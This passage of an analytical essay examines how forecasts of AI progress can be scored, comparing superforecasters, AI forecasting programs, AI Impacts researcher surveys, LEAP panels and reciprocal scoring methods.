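Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI models, which keep improving, with superforecasters' results from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the research on teams and updating supports its point. The objection doesn't prove that a team of superforecasters working today would beat current AI models. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026.

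Good Judgment also questions whether the models make independent forecasts. In an earlier round, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given. A model that copies the market will be only about as accurate as the market. It is unclear whether the current leaders follow market prices as closely.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on them. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut and the market's probability was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence, because the difference improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 on one question.

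None of these results is specific to questions about AI progress. AI was one of 17 categories in FutureEval, and Metaculus didn't report a separate score for it. If the 99 questions had been spread evenly across categories, about six would have been on AI. Some of those might not have been about progress, like a question in the wider tournament on whether OpenAI would file to go public.

AI programs might avoid some of the mistakes that people made in the AI Digest survey. Telling the Future says that its author would need a week for research that a program can do in half an hour. That speed should make it easier to check starting figures and past scores. But Metaculus instructs its programs to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible for most political questions, but it could make forecasts too low on a benchmark where the best score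 can rise by 22 points in six weeks.

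## Forecasts of human-level AI that cannot yet be scored

All the track records compared so far, for both people and programs, depend on questions that resolved within a few years. The best-known AI forecasts are about when machines will match people at all kinds of work, and nobody can score those yet.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 and another gives 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, their Brier scores will be 0.25 and 0.01. If it has, they will be 0.25 and 0.81. Until human-level AI arrives, each passing year can only count against forecasters who expected it soon. Early results on benchmarks have the opposite bias, because they can only count against those who expected slow progress.

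Even the arrival of human-level AI would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because it is a single event and everyone who expected fast progress would be right at the same time.

Short-run accuracy, the obvious substitute for a score, gives little indication of whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the XPT, it had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, and AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmarks about equally well whether they expected human-level AI early or late.

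### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected one of the longest series of these dates. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could take over every occupation. It tells both groups to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work.

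| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 2022 and 2023 dates from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the 2024 dates from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a median answer of 100 years for full automation, which isn't directly comparable with the combined dates in the table.

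AI Impacts gets a combined date by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. It called the result "a complicated aggregate forecast" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The combined date can differ from a typical researcher's. Suppose five researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 90%, 75%, 45%, 30% and 15%. The average is 51%, so the combined date would be about 2042, although three of the five think it will probably take longer.

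AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, but dropped some from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023.

A low response rate matters most if the people who reply expect something different from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations describe the subject only vaguely, and that the project pays respondents to attract people with little interest in it. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A fully representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier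 date.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. The survey's combined date is the consensus of published researchers, most of whom have no known forecasting record. Grace herself recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

### Why the wording changes the date by decades

The two questions should have similar answers. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could also take over every occupation. Full automation of labor, as AI Impacts defines it, should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents to the latest survey forecast that it will come 56 years later.

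One explanation for the gap is that companies need time to adopt new technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey question is about when occupations become automatable, so a respondent who reads it carefully shouldn't add time for adoption. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute.

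AI Impacts assigns the two versions at random, so the two groups of respondents should be about equally good at forecasting. If machines reach both milestones in 2050, the 2024 respondents who considered tasks will have missed by eight years and those who considered occupations by 48. Ranking all the respondents together would then show a large difference in accuracy between two groups with about the same average skill.

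The gap also weakens any claim to have beaten "the researchers' forecast". A forecast of human-level AI in 2065 is 23 years later than the consensus on tasks and 33 years earlier than the consensus on occupations, so the forecaster could call herself either more cautious or more optimistic than the field.

### Milestones along the way

The surveys also cover nearer milestones, which could be scored sooner. In 2023, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new song by a popular musician, and, without help, download and fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose).

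These results don't show precisely how early a milestone arrived. Even if AI passed all three in 2025, forecasters who gave them "at least 50% by 2028" would have been right to consider them likely by then. The song milestone also needs an agreed test, since a casual listener may miss differences that a fan would notice. Fine-tuning is the closest of the three to work that researchers have measured. By the end of 2025, an AI system had scored above the expert reference level on RE-Bench's machine-learning problems. This suggests that fine-tuning may already have been achievable, but RE-Bench tests different tasks.

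A larger surprise may have come in mathematics. OpenAI claims to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. If mathematicians confirm the solution, it will have come about 28 years before the December 2024 respondents expected one, in the same month that AI Impacts published their forecast. The respondents may also have forecast much too late a date for other milestones, but we can't tell from the milestones reached so far which of the rest will come later than forecast.

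AI Impacts reports combined forecasts and differences between groups but doesn't rank named respondents. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that AI Impacts has released anonymised answers from 2023. Outsiders could therefore score individual answers once they agree on which milestones AI has reached, then check whether the more accurate respondents expected human-level AI earlier or later than the rest. But they couldn't identify those respondents and follow them into the next survey.

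Each person's record would also be short, because AI Impacts shows most questions to only 5% to 50% of its respondents. If each person forecast four milestones with independent outcomes, and people differed in skill as much as the Good Judgment volunteers did, luck would account for about 80% of the variation in their scores.

### Do experts know the date better?

Expertise is another possible reason to trust some dates more than others. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They reported that more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. This similarity may mean that experts have no useful knowledge of the question.

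Grace argued in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was based on a spreadsheet error. The published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Her correction removed the evidence that the two groups' predictions were alike, but it didn't show that the experts' predictions were more accurate.

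Later surveys have found large differences between experts and non-experts. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites a 2018 study by Toby Walsh in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061 and the median non-expert by 2039. GovAI also surveyed Americans and combined their answers using the same method as AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which gave a date of 2026.

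The public now tends to expect slower progress than experts do. According to Portfolio, LEAP's public sample expected less progress than its experts on 71% of forecasts. In the spring of 2026, the public's median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, seven years after the experts'. These questions differ from those in the 2018 surveys, so the answers don't prove that the public has changed its mind about human-level AI, but they do make it hard to argue that non-experts are always too optimistic.

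The Americans gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2026. If it hasn't arrived by the end of this year, their forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers' date is 2061, so their forecast can't be scored the same way for another 35 years.

### Comparing the current medians

The best-known current dates refer to different achievements, so a difference between two dates may not be a disagreement.

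| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 |

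The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its question as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote in the institute's summary instead defines AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the other.

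The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date applies only if that happens. On that condition, the experts' median forecasts were a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between those years, in about 2057, though this is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. A headline comparison of 2042 with 2050 therefore understates the difference in dates by about seven years.

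Metaculus's main question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and do well on exams and programming problems. A system could pass these tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Another could meet LEAP's definition without being able to assemble anything, because LEAP leaves out physical work. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported that the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on growth in computing power fell in the 2030s. Metaculus forecasters could expect their milestone in the 2030s and still agree with LEAP about when AI will outperform professionals.

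Kokotajlo's date is for what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the project said its timelines had shortened slightly. If AI replaces programmers in 2028 and outperforms other professionals in 2050, Kokotajlo and the LEAP experts could both be right. To find out whether he beats them on human-level AI, someone would need to collect both forecasts under LEAP's definition and the same conditions.

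### Early to a new consensus

When forecasts move to earlier dates, the people who gave those dates first tend to look right. A researcher who in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence in 2042 would have been 19 years earlier than her colleagues' combined date of 2061. By the end of 2024, the combined date had moved to match hers. She would have anticipated the change in opinion, but machines might still take much longer to reach that level. If they reach it in 2075, her forecast will have been off by 33 years, while a forecast of 2061 will have been off by 14.

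*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a date close to 2042. The median expert in its survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey covered a different group of people and set a lower bar, requiring AI to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But a forecaster who took her date from that survey and never changed it would have looked unusually optimistic beside AI Impacts' 2016 respondents and ordinary beside those of 2024.

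Repeated moves in the same direction can still be useful evidence. If a forecaster expects that next year she will give a higher probability of human-level AI by 2040, she should raise it now. The AI Impacts dates moved earlier three times in a row, as they would if researchers reacted too slowly to progress. But three changes are weak evidence for correcting everyone's forecasts by decades. The date fell by 19 years from 2016 to 2024, and if that pace continued, the forecast date would equal the current year around 2030. Of those 19 years, 13 came from a single change between 2022 and 2023, which was affected by AI Impacts expanding its sample from two publication venues to six.

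LEAP's superforecasters have recently moved closer to its experts on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, and the superforecasters are now about where the experts were in 2025. Nobody will know until 2040 whether either group was right to raise its rating.

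Some of the evidence behind such changes is measurable. In late 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. He says that many people shortened their timelines in response, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anyone who predicted a doubling deserves credit, but turning that forecast into a date for human-level AI requires further assumptions, including how long the acceleration will last and how well benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work, which Naam disputes.

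### Questions settled by opinion

LEAP's question about AGI is intersubjective, meaning that a panel's later opinion, rather than a measured event, will settle it. This lets the institute reward accuracy on subjects that no single test could cover. But the outcome will depend on who is on the panel and how they interpret the definition, as well as on what AI can do.

People can disagree widely about whether an existing system counts as AGI. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% of them believed that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a lower bar than LEAP's. Under a loose definition, a majority of researchers could come to believe that AGI exists without any new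 model, if another 28% changed their minds.

Answers to intersubjective questions are also easy to misread. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen. Readers objected in November 2025, and by early December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

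The correction matters because a share of votes and a probability can be very different. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress. Another might see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance of a majority for rapid progress and the second sees a 23% chance. In general, an expected share of 23% is compatible with anything from a 0% to a 46% chance that at least half the panel will choose that scenario.

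A respondent may not even report the expected share. Suppose she sees a 51% chance that AI will transform the world by 2030 and every panelist will choose rapid progress, and a 49% chance that no panelist will choose it. If the institute penalizes the squared error, her best answer is the mean, 51%. If it penalizes the distance between her answer and the outcome, her best answer is the median, 100%. Under this second penalty, if her 51% fell to 49%, her best answer would fall from 100% to 0%.

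The descriptions also left room for disagreement. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. One critic thought this was close to AGI, but some panelists thought AI had reached the slow scenario by 2025. If such differences persist, a forecaster could predict AI's abilities in 2030 perfectly and still misjudge the vote.

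Still, the panelists who vote in 2030 will have seen five more years of progress. A forecaster who correctly expects a surprise can therefore score well on an intersubjective question, provided that most of the panel recognises what has happened. The panel's judgement does add some noise to the scores.

Reciprocal scoring can be done before the outcome is known. Organisers ask two groups the same question and pay the members of each for predicting the other group's median. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other group to think carefully about the question will do the same, as the best way to predict its answer. The XPT used this kind of reward for its long-range questions, including those on human extinction.

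Comparing each forecast with the group's median can separate careful forecasters from careless ones. Someone who misreads the question or ignores well-known evidence will usually give a forecast far from a sensible group's median, and the same mistakes would probably also worsen their score against actual outcomes.

The method works badly when a forecaster has good evidence that the others lack. Suppose she expects human-level AI in 2035 but believes the other group's median will be 2050. She earns the most by answering 2050, so her own view never appears in the results. If both groups answer 2050, organisers might take the agreement as a sign of accuracy, even though some members were only predicting the other group's median.

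The problem is worse if both groups share a bias, because reciprocal scoring then penalizes a forecaster who corrects for it and gives a perfect score to one who copies the biased consensus. No forecaster can beat the consensus under this method, because it treats the consensus as the right answer.
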